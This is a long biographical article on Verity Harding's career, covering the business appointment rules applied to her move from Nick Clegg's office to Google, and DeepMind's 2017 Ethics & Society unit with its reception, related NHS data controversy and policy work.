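# Verity Harding: from Nick Clegg's office to head of policy at DeepMind

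## From the Deputy Prime Minister's office to Google in 2013

Verity Harding (born 1984) is a British adviser on technology policy who was the first global head of public policy at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns. Before joining Google in 2013, she worked in the British government for Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader and Deputy Prime Minister in the 2010 to 2015 coalition with the Conservatives. Her move is an example of the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the companies that government regulates or buys from. The official paperwork on her move is public and shows fairly exactly what the government asked of her when she left and when those obligations ended.

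Her main posts, as they appear in government records and in profiles such as the University of Cambridge's *Verity Harding*, are these:

- By November 2011, until May 2013: special adviser to Clegg
- From July 2013: Public Policy Manager at Google UK, and at some point Head of Security Policy for Google in Europe
- From 2016: head of policy at DeepMind, where in 2017 she co-founded the research unit DeepMind Ethics & Society
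- From 2022: researcher at Cambridge, at first on secondment from DeepMind, and founder of the consultancy Formation Advisory
- March 2024: publication of her book, *AI Needs You*

### Clegg's adviser on home affairs and justice

A special adviser is a political appointee who advises a UK minister and is paid as a temporary civil servant. Permanent officials must stay impartial, so special advisers handle party business, such as bargaining with the other coalition party or winning over backbench MPs. The job ends when the minister leaves office or, at the latest, just after a general election, according to the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026).

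Clegg needed more advisers than most ministers did. He ran no large department, and his party had few ministers, so Conservatives could settle policy in much of Whitehall without involving a Liberal Democrat. *Special Treatment*, a comment piece from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains his decision to appoint about six more advisers this way. The coalition had promised to limit the number of advisers and began with 66. Clegg's additions took the total to around 80.

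One of the new posts covered the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice, two of the most sensitive departments in government. A Whitehall source told the Sunday Times that Theresa May, the Conservative Home Secretary, did not want a Liberal Democrat to have "access to everything that crosses her desk", a remark reprinted in Liberal Democrat Voice's *‘Nick Clegg in drive to boost Liberal Democrats’ influence’*. Harding held the brief by October 2012, according to the UK government's *Special Advisers in Post on Friday 19 October 2012* (2012). She was a fairly junior adviser, in pay band 1, which ran from £40,352 to £54,121.

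Her best-documented work there is on equal marriage. In July 2013, when the bill for same-sex marriage in England and Wales became law, Caron Lindsay, the editor of a party website, thanked her in Liberal Democrat Voice's *The Liberal Democrat Equal Marriage Act Roll of Honour*. Lindsay wrote that Harding had "helped shape the act" by getting as much of the party's policy into it as she could. Lindsay is a sympathetic source, but her description fits the job of an adviser in Harding's position.

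Harding's part in surveillance policy is harder to trace. The big argument between Clegg and the Home Office in these years was over the draft Communications Data Bill of June 2012, which critics called the Snooper's Charter. May wanted police to keep their access to records of who contacts whom as people moved from telephones to the internet. ITPro's *Nick Clegg veto may not spell end for Snooper's Charter* reported that Clegg said on his weekly radio show that the proposals were "not going to happen" with his party in government. The bill fell within Harding's brief and she very likely worked on it, but there is no public record of what she advised. The closest evidence is a complaint by Lindsay, in *Some more information on the reasoning behind Nick Clegg’s approval*, that the Home Office kept outmanoeuvring the party. Lindsay wondered whether it was a coincidence that the "excellent Special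 Adviser" there, whom she did not name, had recently left.

### The rules for leaving government

The business appointment rules are the UK rules on jobs that ministers and officials take within two years of leaving government. In 2013 a committee of eight part-time members, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), advised on the more senior cases. For a special adviser the procedure in ACOBA's *Fifteenth Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014) went like this:

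1. The adviser filled in a form about the old job and the new one. It asked about dealings with the new employer or its competitors over the previous two years, and about any work on policy that could affect them.
2. A manager countersigned the form, and the department added its own first view of what conditions would be appropriate.
3. ACOBA considered the case, took further evidence if it wanted any, and offered the applicant a meeting. It aimed to finish within 20 working days.
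4. ACOBA sent its recommendation to the department's permanent secretary, the most senior official there, who made the decision.
5. The department told the new employer about any conditions. ACOBA published its advice once the person had started the job or announced it.

Among ordinary civil servants, ACOBA, a national committee, reviewed only the top grades' cases, while departments handled the rest. It reviewed every special adviser's case, whatever their seniority, which is why it looked at the case of someone in pay band 1.

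The possible conditions included a waiting period, a ban on lobbying government for the new employer, and a requirement to stay out of certain parts of the employer's business. None could last more than two years from the last day of paid service. ACOBA attributed this limit to human rights law and the law on restraint of trade, under which restrictions on employment must be proportionate. It could also call an appointment unsuitable, but did not do so in 2013-14, when it handled 216 applications from 83 people.

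ACOBA had no legal right to stop anyone taking a job and no powers to check whether people kept to its conditions. Its only sanction was publicity. When four appointments that year turned out to have begun or been agreed before anyone asked for advice, it published a note of concern.

### What the government asked of Harding

Harding left in May 2013. ACOBA (2013) recorded on 30 June that the Cabinet Office had accepted its advice to approve the Google post "subject to conditions", and she started in July. There was no waiting period. Under the two conditions given in the annual report, she could not draw on privileged information from her time as an adviser and, for one year from her last day of service, could not become personally involved in lobbying ministers or officials on behalf of Google, its parent company or its clients.

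One year was less than the two given to Joanne Foster, who left the same office that October for a public relations firm, and to Stephen Gethins and Joel Kenrick, special advisers from other parts of government whose cases appear in the same report. The difference looks odd, because ACOBA thought Foster's new job was unlikely to involve government, whereas dealing with government is a large part of a public policy manager's job. When Katie O'Donovan later held the same title at Google UK, she was responsible for engagement with the UK government on economic policy, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Katie O'Donovan*.

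ACOBA gave no reason for the shorter ban. Perhaps it thought a two-year ban would make the job unworkable. That year it also softened a ban for Michael Anderson, who was leaving the Department for International Development to run a children's charity, but in his case it explained the public interest grounds.

ACOBA said it had taken into account that, in her last two years of service, Harding had had no official or contractual dealings with Google and no access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. The hospitality registers are consistent with this, though they are weak evidence because they leave out ordinary meetings. The Deputy Prime Minister's Office's *October to December 2011 release of Special Advisers* (2012) lists a charity dinner with KPMG, and the office's *January to March 2012 release of Special Advisers* (2012) lists KPMG again, along with the broadcaster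 BSkyB and the drinks company Diageo. Google does not appear, and Harding declared nothing from July 2012 to March 2013.

In Foster's case, ACOBA also noted that she had not worked on any policy that could affect her new employer. It published no such statement about Harding, whose brief included the Home Office while the department was trying to pass a law on internet records. The entries for Gethins and Kenrick also lack the statement, so the omission may only reflect uneven drafting. But the published summary leaves open whether Harding had worked on policy that could affect Google, which is the main question about a Home Office adviser's move there.

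The conditions were light by later standards, as a 2025 case suggests. Cassian Horowitz, a former head of strategic communications at 10 Downing Street, took a job in the United States running the online presence of Google's executives. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) contains several pages of reasoning and Google's written agreement to comply.

| | Foster, 2013 | Harding, 2013 | Horowitz, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
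| New job | Consultant, PHA Media | Public Policy Manager, Google UK | Head of Executive Digital Communications, Google (US) |
| No use of privileged information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lobbying ban | Two years | One year | Two years |
| No advice on government bids or contracts | Not imposed | Not imposed | Two years |
| No first approach to government for the employer | Not imposed | Not imposed | Two years |

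Horowitz had been out of government for more than twelve months, and his new job had nothing to do with Britain, but ACOBA still gave him much stricter terms than Harding. By then it treated a two-year lobbying ban as standard for senior leavers, and it also barred Horowitz from using his government contacts indirectly. Harding's ban covered only lobbying she was personally involved in, so on its wording she could have advised colleagues at Google on how to approach her old department from her first day. The Horowitz letter came not long before the government closed ACOBA in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over cases of officials and special advisers, and the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over those of ministers.

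Harding's lobbying ban ended in May 2014, when she had been at Google for about ten months. The requirement to seek approval for a new job ended in May 2015, two years after she left government. No condition under the rules could last beyond that date, though ordinary duties of confidentiality, such as those under the Official Secrets Act, can. The rules therefore did not apply to her DeepMind post, which dates from 2016. Bach (2018) reported in Fortune that Clegg joined Facebook in October 2018. The rules did not apply to that move either, because he had left office more than three years before.

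### Security policy at Google

Sources differ on Harding's job title at Google. ACOBA approved her as Public Policy Manager for Google UK. The Cambridge profile and Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding* both give Head of Security Policy for Google in Europe, without dates. She most likely started in the first job and moved up to the second. If she did so before May 2015, it is unclear whether she needed fresh approval, because the 2013 rules required an application for "any new appointment or employment" and did not mention promotions. ACOBA addressed this in its letter to Horowitz by telling him to report any change of role within the company.

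According to the Cambridge profile, Harding's security work covered online extremism and encryption. On extremism, a company like Google, which owns YouTube, has to decide what to remove, how quickly and at whose request. On encryption, it has to decide whether to keep the ability to give the police readable messages when they ask, an issue close to Clegg and May's argument about communications data. The Home Office is responsible for both subjects in Britain. Harding had read its papers on behalf of a sceptical coalition partner, and she now worked on much the same questions for a company whose cooperation the department wanted.

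This shows how little the two conditions could do, though it is not evidence that she misused anything. Nobody could check whether she kept to the one on privileged information, and neither covered general knowledge of how the Home Office makes decisions and where it will compromise. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll*, a 2026 article about later moves of this kind, argues that such knowledge is a large part of what technology companies are paying for.

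People had already objected to similar hires. In July 2012 it emerged that a manager at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had become a privacy policy manager at Google. The regulator had recently drawn criticism for its investigation of Google's Street View cars, and the MP Robert Halfon asked whether the public could still have confidence in it (IAPP, 2012). The regulator replied that the employee had played no part in the investigation and was still legally bound to confidentiality. That case was arguably more serious because the regulator had been investigating Google, whereas Harding had no official dealings with the company to declare.

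### The Google Transparency Project's count

Harding's move drew wider notice in June 2016, when a campaign called the Google Transparency Project published a study of Google's hiring in Europe. The study, now available as the Tech Transparency Project's *Google's European Revolving Door*, found that since 2005 at least 65 people had moved from government to Google and 15 from Google to government. At least 26 of the hires were UK public officials, from 17 state bodies. Hiring peaked at 18 in 2011, just after the European Commission opened its first antitrust investigation into the company. Margaret Hodge, a Labour MP, told the project she had "absolutely no doubt" that such hiring was part of Google's strategy.

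The count is loose. The 15 moves into government include Eric Schmidt's seat on David Cameron's business advisory council, which he held while executive chairman of Google. Nigel Huddleston is listed among five "full revolvers", people who supposedly went from government to Google and back or the reverse, although by the project's own account he came to Google from the Conservative Party. The study also doesn't compare Google with other companies of its size or give the total number of policy staff it hired. It is decent evidence that these moves were common, but it doesn't show whether they were more common at Google than at its rivals, or whether they changed any decision.

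Its funding was also a problem. The project belonged to Campaign for Accountability, an American non-profit, and would not name its backers. Inverse's *Google Hiring EU Government Officials to Gain Influence, Project Claims* noted that Fortune had suggested Google competitors Microsoft and Oracle as possible funders. That August, Oracle confirmed it was a contributor. Neither the study nor the Inverse article includes a reply from Google.

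The three-sentence passage on Harding gives her job with Clegg, the year Google hired her, and her later position as policy manager at DeepMind. It then describes DeepMind's recent deal for the health records of 1.6 million NHS patients, which were used in Streams, its app for hospital clinicians. A reader could easily conclude that her government contacts had helped to win that deal. The project offered no evidence that she had any part in the deal, and did not mention the 2013 approval or the lobbying ban, which had ended two years earlier.

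## The launch of DeepMind Ethics &amp; Society in 2017

In October 2017 DeepMind launched DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit led by Harding and her colleague Sean Legassick. By then the company had declined for three years to name the members of its ethics board, and had been answering questions for more than a year about its use of NHS patient records. Many reporters judged the new unit in light of both issues.

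### The ethics board that Google promised

In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, which Facebook had also wanted to buy, for a reported £400 million. The terms of the sale included an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology, according to VentureBeat's *Alphabet's DeepMind sets up ethics and society unit to research real-world impact*. DeepMind maintained that the board existed but would not disclose who sat on it or what it discussed.

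Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, told Wired UK in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* that the board had some outside members and had been "reasonably successful". It dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, which he thought was ten to 30 years away. That focus explained why DeepMind might want another body for nearer problems, but not why the board had to keep its members' names secret.

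Even the date of the board's first meeting is uncertain. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) put it in early 2016, but Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes a safety board meeting at Elon Musk's company SpaceX before the rival laboratory OpenAI was founded in 2015. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans there and then used what they had heard against DeepMind. That experience might have made DeepMind wary of outside overseers, but it is a better reason to choose them carefully than to hide their names.

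### Streams and the Information Commissioner's finding

The Streams app alerted clinicians to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free NHS trust in London signed the agreement behind the app on 30 September 2015. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the agreement covered about 1.6 million partial records, with information that identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years.

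The agreement was signed before Harding joined DeepMind in 2016. She was already working for Google, however, and the trust signed with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. There is no public evidence that she was involved, and her known work at Google, on extremism and encryption, was in a different field.

On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The trust had supplied the records for safety tests of the app without adequately telling patients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) noted breaches of at least four of the act's principles. The regulator asked the trust to do four things, which Patient Safety Learning's *Royal Free* (2017) lists:

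- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials
- set out how it would meet its duty of confidence to patients
- complete a privacy impact assessment
- commission an audit of the trial, which the Commissioner could publish

The regulator found against the trust and, as Science|Business' *UK regulator faults sharing of patient data in Google trial* (2017) reported, took no action against Google. Some coverage of the ethics unit, such as The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017), instead described the failure to inform patients as the company's. DeepMind did accept some blame, admitting that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data".

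### The founding post of 3 October 2017

DeepMind announced the unit three months after the ruling. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) gave it two aims: to help technologists put ethics into practice, and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. Their premise was that all AI applications should remain under "meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes.

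They did not define meaningful human control, and left its practical meaning to research. That is reasonable for a research unit, but it made the premise a weak constraint on DeepMind. For example, a judge who sees a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend still makes the decision, so a human is in control in some sense, but the judge may have no way to check the estimate. DeepMind could have accepted or rejected such a system without contradicting the post.

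Legassick and Harding also announced five principles, which they had developed with the unit's outside advisers, other academics and civil society groups. Science Trends' *Google's DeepMind launches AI ethics research unit* summarised them in some detail:

- Social benefit: developers should create AI in ways that serve societies and the environment around the world.
- Rigour and evidence: the unit would open its research to peer review and criticism.
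- Transparency and openness: the unit would be open about its partners and projects, give unrestricted grants and make no attempt to influence the results. Outside researchers would disclose any money they received from it.
- Diversity and interdisciplinarity: the unit would draw on many disciplines and points of view.
- Collaboration and inclusion: the unit would support public and academic debate about AI.

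Nearly all of this was about how the unit would do research. Only the principle of social benefit was about the technology itself, and it was too general to rule out any particular product. The promises about grants were the most concrete. DeepMind appears to have kept at least some of them, since its later page *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful* mentions unrestricted grants to several universities. But Wired UK reported that the amounts might sometimes remain secret. In those cases, readers of a funded study could know that DeepMind had paid for it without knowing whether the sum was large enough to make the researchers depend on the company.

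The unit had six research themes, according to Wired UK:

- whether AI systems protect privacy, treat people fairly and are open to inspection
- the effects of AI on the economy
- how to govern AI and who should answer for its results
- how to handle the risks from AI
- which moral values AI systems should follow
- uses of AI against global problems

These covered subjects as different as algorithmic bias, the future of work and lethal autonomous weapons. Health data would have fitted under privacy, but Legassick and Harding did not mention Streams, the NHS or the ethics board in their post. The research they cited as important, such as the journalist Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms, was about other people's systems.

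The unit began with about eight full-time staff and planned to grow to around 25 within a year. It intended to publish its first research in early 2018 and to work with university centres such as the AI Now Institute in New York and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The day after the launch, the Royal Society (2017) announced a joint series of public lectures with DeepMind.

It also had six unpaid outside advisers, the Fellows:

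- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford known for his work on existential risk from AI
- Diane Coyle, an economist at the University of Manchester
- Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton
- Christiana Figueres, a diplomat and climate campaigner
- James Manyika, chair of the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm
- Jeffrey Sachs, a development economist at Columbia

### What power the unit and its Fellows had

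The unit could choose research questions, pay outsiders to work on them, publish the results and advise colleagues. Reports differed on how closely it would work with DeepMind's engineers, though both accounts could be true of an advisory team. The Verge wrote that its researchers would work in parallel with the product staff and would not help make the products. Suleyman told Wired UK that he wanted anthropologists, sociologists and specialists on bias in-house to give "feedback and guidance" to research and software teams.

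Legassick and Harding claimed no stronger powers for the unit, such as a right to inspect a product before release, to delay or stop a project, or to receive an answer when managers rejected its advice. DeepMind may have had unpublished internal arrangements, but on the public record its managers could ignore the unit. Gizmodo Australia raised this concern when it asked what would happen if the unit advised against using AI in an area that Google expected to be profitable.

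Wired UK suggested that the unit might spot problems like those in the Streams agreement in future and deal with them openly. To catch the problems in the Streams agreement itself, the unit would have needed to see it before the trust signed, and DeepMind announced no rule requiring anyone to show the unit such agreements.

DeepMind wrote that the Fellows would "help provide oversight, critical feedback and guidance" for the unit's research strategy and work programme, a passage that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* (2023) quotes. So they oversaw the unit's research rather than DeepMind's, which put them a step further from the products. Coyle described her role as reviewing research, taking part in workshops and giving feedback.

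The Fellows' one real source of influence was that none of them had signed a non-disclosure agreement. "I can say what I like about anything, anywhere," Coyle told Wired UK. A public complaint from Bostrom or Sachs would have embarrassed DeepMind. But a company is unlikely to show unreleased work to people who are free to talk about it, so this freedom probably also limited what the Fellows could see.

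DeepMind now had several bodies that could claim to oversee its ethics, and they were easy to confuse. Quartz had to remove a sentence from *DeepMind now has two ethics groups, but one of them is still secret* about uncertainty over how DeepMind reviewed its NHS work, because a separate panel of outside experts already reviewed that work.

| Body | Subject | Members | Publicly known role |
|---|---|---|---|
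| Ethics and safety board | Artificial general intelligence | Not disclosed | Guidance on long-term challenges, powers not disclosed |
| Health review panel | DeepMind's work with the NHS | Nine outside experts | Scrutiny of that work |
| DeepMind Ethics & Society | Effects of AI on society | About eight staff | Research, grants and advice to colleagues |
| Fellows | The unit's research programme | Six unpaid outsiders | Advice to the unit |

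Harding's position was awkward too. She had been DeepMind's head of policy since 2016 and seems to have kept that job while co-leading the unit. It is hard to represent a company to governments while running research that might embarrass it, even for someone sincere about both. But the arrangement also had an advantage, since a head of policy would know which questions ministers and regulators were asking.

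### The reception, and DeepMind's replies

Some commentators took the unit seriously as research. The Verge called it evidence that DeepMind was "actively and openly considering" the effects of AI on society. Coyle argued that it could do work that universities found difficult, because academic careers and most research funding reward staying within one discipline. Bostrom thought it would expose DeepMind to a wider range of critical views. Coyle and Bostrom were not neutral, since they were Fellows of the unit, but Coyle's point about universities doesn't depend on trusting DeepMind.

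Other journalists saw the unit as a response to the health-data affair. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) made the connection in its title. The rest of the headline of The Register's *DeepMind now has an ethics unit* said that such a unit "may have helped" when DeepMind took in the health records. Suleyman replied that DeepMind had taken "serious measures" to be open and had set up the panel of independent reviewers. He also described the rules on NHS data as ambiguous and hard to navigate.

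The chronology gives DeepMind a partial defence. Wired UK reported that the unit had been in development for 18 months, which means work began around April 2016. If that is right, the July 2017 ruling cannot have prompted it. The figure is weaker evidence against the broader claim that the row over patient data had some influence. Jordan (2017), in *Notes from the IAPP Europe Managing Director, 7 July 2017*, recalled asking in May 2016 whether patients had signed up for the sharing of their records. The row and the planning therefore began at about the same time, and DeepMind had well over a year to adapt its plans as the criticism grew. Wired UK did not explain where the 18-month figure came from, and it is unclear what counted as development.

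Suleyman traced the idea further back, to his years as an activist and adviser before DeepMind's founding in 2010. Mallaby's book offers some support for this, since according to the LessWrong review it portrays him as the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. Quite possibly, he had wanted something like the unit for years and the trouble over Streams made it easier to get approval.

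The harshest critics made a charge now known as ethics washing, that a company uses talk of ethics to improve its image or avoid binding rules. Without using that term, Gizmodo Australia called the launch "a smooth PR move", and Quartz complained that large technology companies had spent a year "making a big show of commitment to ethics" while producing little of value. Quartz also saw no indication that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work.

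DeepMind answered the charge about image by promising to publish all the unit's research in full and leaving the Fellows free to criticise. Suleyman said that he expected scepticism and shared some of the concerns, and that in a year he might be admitting that parts of the plan weren't right. DeepMind's reply about its own work was weaker. Suleyman promised that the unit's specialists would advise DeepMind's teams, but outsiders could not check private advice, and he did not promise that the specialists would publish assessments of DeepMind's products.

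Neither Quartz nor Gizmodo Australia offered evidence that DeepMind was using the unit to argue against binding rules. The complaint about image was partly a prediction in October 2017, because the unit had not yet published anything.

Wired UK raised a different concern, that a Google-owned company was stockpiling talent. If the best researchers on AI and society worked for DeepMind, fewer would be left to criticise it from outside. Suleyman answered that engineers needed these researchers working beside them, because reading an outside paper would not change how they thought. He also pointed to the unit's plans to fund independent research. Bostrom defended the unit, saying it would be worrying if there were "only one voice speaking on these issues", whether a company or a government, but that many others were speaking too.

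The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that examines ethical questions in biology and medicine, questioned the unit's independence without doubting anyone's motives. It expected the unit to be an important source of knowledge, but thought that a unit inside DeepMind, itself part of Google, could not be independent enough to build public confidence. It considered independent advice more likely to come from work by the Royal Society, the British Academy and partners including the Nuffield Foundation. The foundation helps to fund the Council, so the Council had some interest in that answer. Still, the objection is hard to answer. Unrestricted grants and outspoken Fellows could make the unit's research more trustworthy, but DeepMind still employed its staff and set its budget.

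## What DeepMind's ethics and policy teams did after the launch

Much of DeepMind Ethics & Society's known work in its first year was public engagement. It helped put on lectures and debates and paid for a citizens' jury whose methods and conclusions are public in some detail. Harding also took part in the Partnership on AI and an expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

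### Lectures, debates and research

Critics spoke at the events. At a Wired Live session in 2017, Joy Buolamwini, head of the Algorithmic Justice League, joined experts from Human Rights Watch, the disarmament group Article 36 and the British armed forces. They discussed algorithmic bias and limits on lethal autonomous weapons, according to DeepMind's review of the year, *2017* (2017).

The lectures with the Royal Society, titled *You and AI*, followed in 2018. The speakers included DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute and a prominent critic of the technology industry. The series was part of the Royal Society's own policy work on machine learning, so it was more than a showcase for DeepMind, but it didn't commit the company to anything.

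DeepMind's researchers also worked on fairness, one of the unit's themes. In 2019 Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac, who both appear with Harding in DeepMind's podcast episode *AI for everyone*, published a method for tracing unfairness in a dataset by drawing the causes behind the data as a diagram of arrows. If a university admits fewer women than men, for example, the diagram separates a direct effect of sex on the decision from an effect that runs through the choice of department. People can then argue about which of the two is unfair.

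### The RSA's citizens' jury

In 2018 the RSA, a London charity that works on social and economic questions, ran a project with DeepMind on automated decision systems. These are computer systems that make or inform decisions about a person or business. The project began with a YouGov survey of 2,074 UK adults. Balaram, Greenham and Leonard reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 32% knew that organisations used AI to make decisions, and only 9% knew of automated decision systems in criminal justice. About 60% opposed using such systems in criminal justice or the workplace.

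A citizens' jury is a small, mixed group of people who hear evidence on a question and try to reach a shared answer. This one had between 25 and 29 members from across England and Wales, recruited by a market research company and paid for their time. They met over four days between May and October 2018 and questioned 24 expert witnesses. Their question was "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" Their answers varied by field, according to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* of October 2019:

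- Workplace: jurors were open to a system that decided on pay rises or promotions, provided that staff knew about it and, where possible, knew its criteria. One juror asked whether a system at a mostly white and male company would favour white men.
- The NHS: there was broad support, apparently because jurors trusted the health service and knew it was short of money and staff. Their main worry was that data collected to train a system might end up in other uses, such as decisions on insurance claims.
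- Criminal justice: views were mixed. Some jurors would let a system inform a judge or custody officer but not make the final decision.

Across all three, the jurors wanted unbiased training data, independent external audits, a legal requirement to explain particular decisions, and a right of appeal.

Jurors were more positive about these systems at work than the survey respondents had been, and the RSA thought the process had calmed some of the more alarmist fears. Another possible explanation is that the jury was more positive than the public from the start, because the organisers aimed for a roughly equal split between people with positive, negative and neutral attitudes to technology. The RSA also wrote the summaries of the discussions, although the jurors checked them at the next session.

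DeepMind commissioned and funded the jury but, according to the RSA, played no part in devising or delivering it. An advisory board that included people from Accenture and Samsung, but nobody from DeepMind, helped choose the witnesses. The RSA disclosed DeepMind's funding, as the unit had promised its partners would, but its short note on the partnership doesn't give the amount.

The weak point was how the jury's results would be used, which the RSA called "potentially the most crucial point". It warned that ignoring the results could damage public trust. The jurors had produced general conditions for anyone who uses automated decisions, but DeepMind had not tied any of its own decisions to their answer. They last met on 13 October 2018. About a month later, Google took over DeepMind's health business, including Streams, and DeepMind began winding up the independent panel that reviewed its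 health work. The jurors had wanted outside audits and worried about the later use of health data, so they would probably have had views on these changes.

### What DeepMind told Parliament

Although Harding had been head of policy since 2016, DeepMind's founders and health researchers represented the company in its best-documented meetings with Parliament. Eight members of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence visited DeepMind on 13 September 2017 and met Hassabis, Suleyman and Joe Ledsam, a clinical research scientist. The note of the visit in the committee's report, *AI in the UK*, does not mention Harding. DeepMind also sent the committee written evidence. In January 2018 Dominic King, the clinical lead of DeepMind Health, appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was studying algorithms in decision-making, according to the committee's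 *Oral evidence* (2018).

Harding may have prepared her colleagues for these meetings, as policy staff often do, but there is rarely a public record of such work. Government departments publish details of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but these usually list the organisation and not the people who attended, so they are a poor guide to what any one employee did.

The note of the Lords visit records that DeepMind expected AI to assist human workers, not replace them. It also records a concern that premature regulation could hinder research. The note does not attribute this concern to anyone, but it appears among points about DeepMind's work in the UK and was very likely the company's own. The group also discussed a kite mark, a label for AI products that met an agreed standard, as a possible first step towards industry-led regulation. The peers heard that DeepMind would set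 up an internal ethics unit within the next year, and the company announced one 20 days later.

Some of the committee's 2018 conclusions would have suited DeepMind. Its chairman, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, told the Lords that the committee had not proposed a new regulator for AI and saw a strong potential role for ethics advisory boards in companies (Hansard (2018)). But the committee had received about 225 written submissions and held 22 evidence sessions, so these views are hard to attribute to one visit. It also wanted the government and the competition authority to review whether large technology companies were monopolising data, which Google is unlikely to have asked for.

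In the same debate, in November 2018, Lord Hollick, who had been on the visit, recalled hearing at DeepMind that Google had given an undertaking that the health business would remain part of DeepMind and stay in London. Google had absorbed the business the week before the debate. The committee's note does not mention any undertaking, so the claim rests on Hollick's memory, but he made it in public and in front of colleagues who had been on the visit. If he was right, DeepMind had passed on an assurance that only Google could keep, which is a serious limit on what any head of policy at a subsidiary, however honest, can offer a government.

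DeepMind remained on good terms with ministers after the episode. The UK government had made Hassabis an adviser to its new Office for AI earlier in 2018. In December 2025, after Harding had left, the company and the science department agreed to work together on AI for science and on security in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025).

### The Partnership on AI

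Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016 as a forum where competing companies could discuss the effects of AI with academics and campaigners. DeepMind co-chaired it in 2017, when it gained 43 commercial and non-profit members and a new executive director, Terah Lyons. Harding led one of its working groups with Edward Felten, a Fellow of DeepMind's unit, and later served as the Partnership's treasurer.

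Two University of Cambridge profiles credit Harding with having "co-founded" the Partnership, one from shortly before her book came out and a later one from the Bennett School of Public Policy. A third profile, which Jesus College, Cambridge, published while she was on secondment, describes her only as the Partnership's treasurer. But AFP's *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) called the Partnership "industry-founded", and Balaram and colleagues wrote that leading technology companies had founded it.

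The two versions are compatible. "Co-founded" fairly describes DeepMind's role in the Partnership. Harding took up her DeepMind post in the year the Partnership was founded, so she could well have been one of several people who set it up, but the claim that she co-founded it depends on her own profiles.

The main criticism of the Partnership is that its corporate members could use it to look responsible without changing what they did. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020, complaining that the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult campaigners systematically. To address worries about control, the founders had given companies and outsiders equal numbers of seats on the board, but member companies still did not have to follow the Partnership's recommendations.

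### The OECD expert group

In 2018 and 2019 Harding was also in a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, unions and campaign groups who helped the OECD prepare its principles on AI. Her University of Cambridge profile calls the group the Network of AI Experts, but that is the name of a successor the OECD set up in 2020.

The OECD adopted the principles in May 2019, and the G20 drew on them for its own a month later. The five that apply to people who build or run AI systems ask for:

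- benefits to people and the planet
- respect for human rights, democratic values and fairness
- enough openness for people to understand and challenge results
- security and safety throughout a system's life
- accountability for how the system works

Another five recommendations are for governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change. Countries that sign up make a political commitment that is not legally binding, and no court or regulator can enforce it against a company.

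A company's representative in the expert group could propose wording and argue that a requirement was impractical. Governments then negotiated the final text, so no company could dictate or veto it. The worry is that companies will favour language that leaves them room for interpretation. The principle on transparency, for instance, asks for information "appropriate to the context", which a company could read generously or narrowly. The RSA's jurors had wanted a legal requirement to explain decisions. But the 42 countries that signed up in 2019 would probably not have agreed on anything much stricter. No public evidence shows which words, if any, came from Harding.

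### The end of the unit and Harding's departure

IBTimes UK and others reported at the launch that the ethics unit had a target of 25 people, but DeepMind does not seem to have announced whether the unit reached it. In December 2017, DeepMind still publicly named five of the six Fellows, all except Felten, as guides to the unit's research.

The unit kept its name until at least 2019, when the podcast billed Harding as its co-lead. By the time of her secondment, the Jesus College profile listed her as global head of DeepMind's "Policy and Partnerships team", which it described as a research and engagement unit exploring "the real-world impacts of artificial intelligence". DeepMind had described the ethics unit in almost the same words in 2017. The most likely explanation is that DeepMind merged the unit with Harding's policy staff between 2019 and 2022, apparently without announcing it. If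 so, the people who studied DeepMind's effects on society were now on the same team as the people who represented it to governments. The profile credits Harding alone with founding the team, whereas she and Legassick had launched the ethics unit together.

The company continued this kind of research under other names. More recently, Google planned to move a 90-person team that assessed the risks and social effects of AI out of Google DeepMind, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Some members worried that the move would harm their work. The team did not clearly grow out of the 2017 unit, but managers could reorganise both at will.

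Harding went to Cambridge on secondment in 2022 to study how societies had governed earlier technologies. For a time, she was researching technology governance while still attached to a company that governments might want to regulate. The Jesus College profile disclosed this. She had left DeepMind by early 2024, when the profile written just before her book came out described her "decade at Alphabet", Google's parent company, in the past tense. She had joined Google in July 2013, so a full decade would put her departure around mid-2023.

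## AI Needs You and Harding's later advice on governing AI

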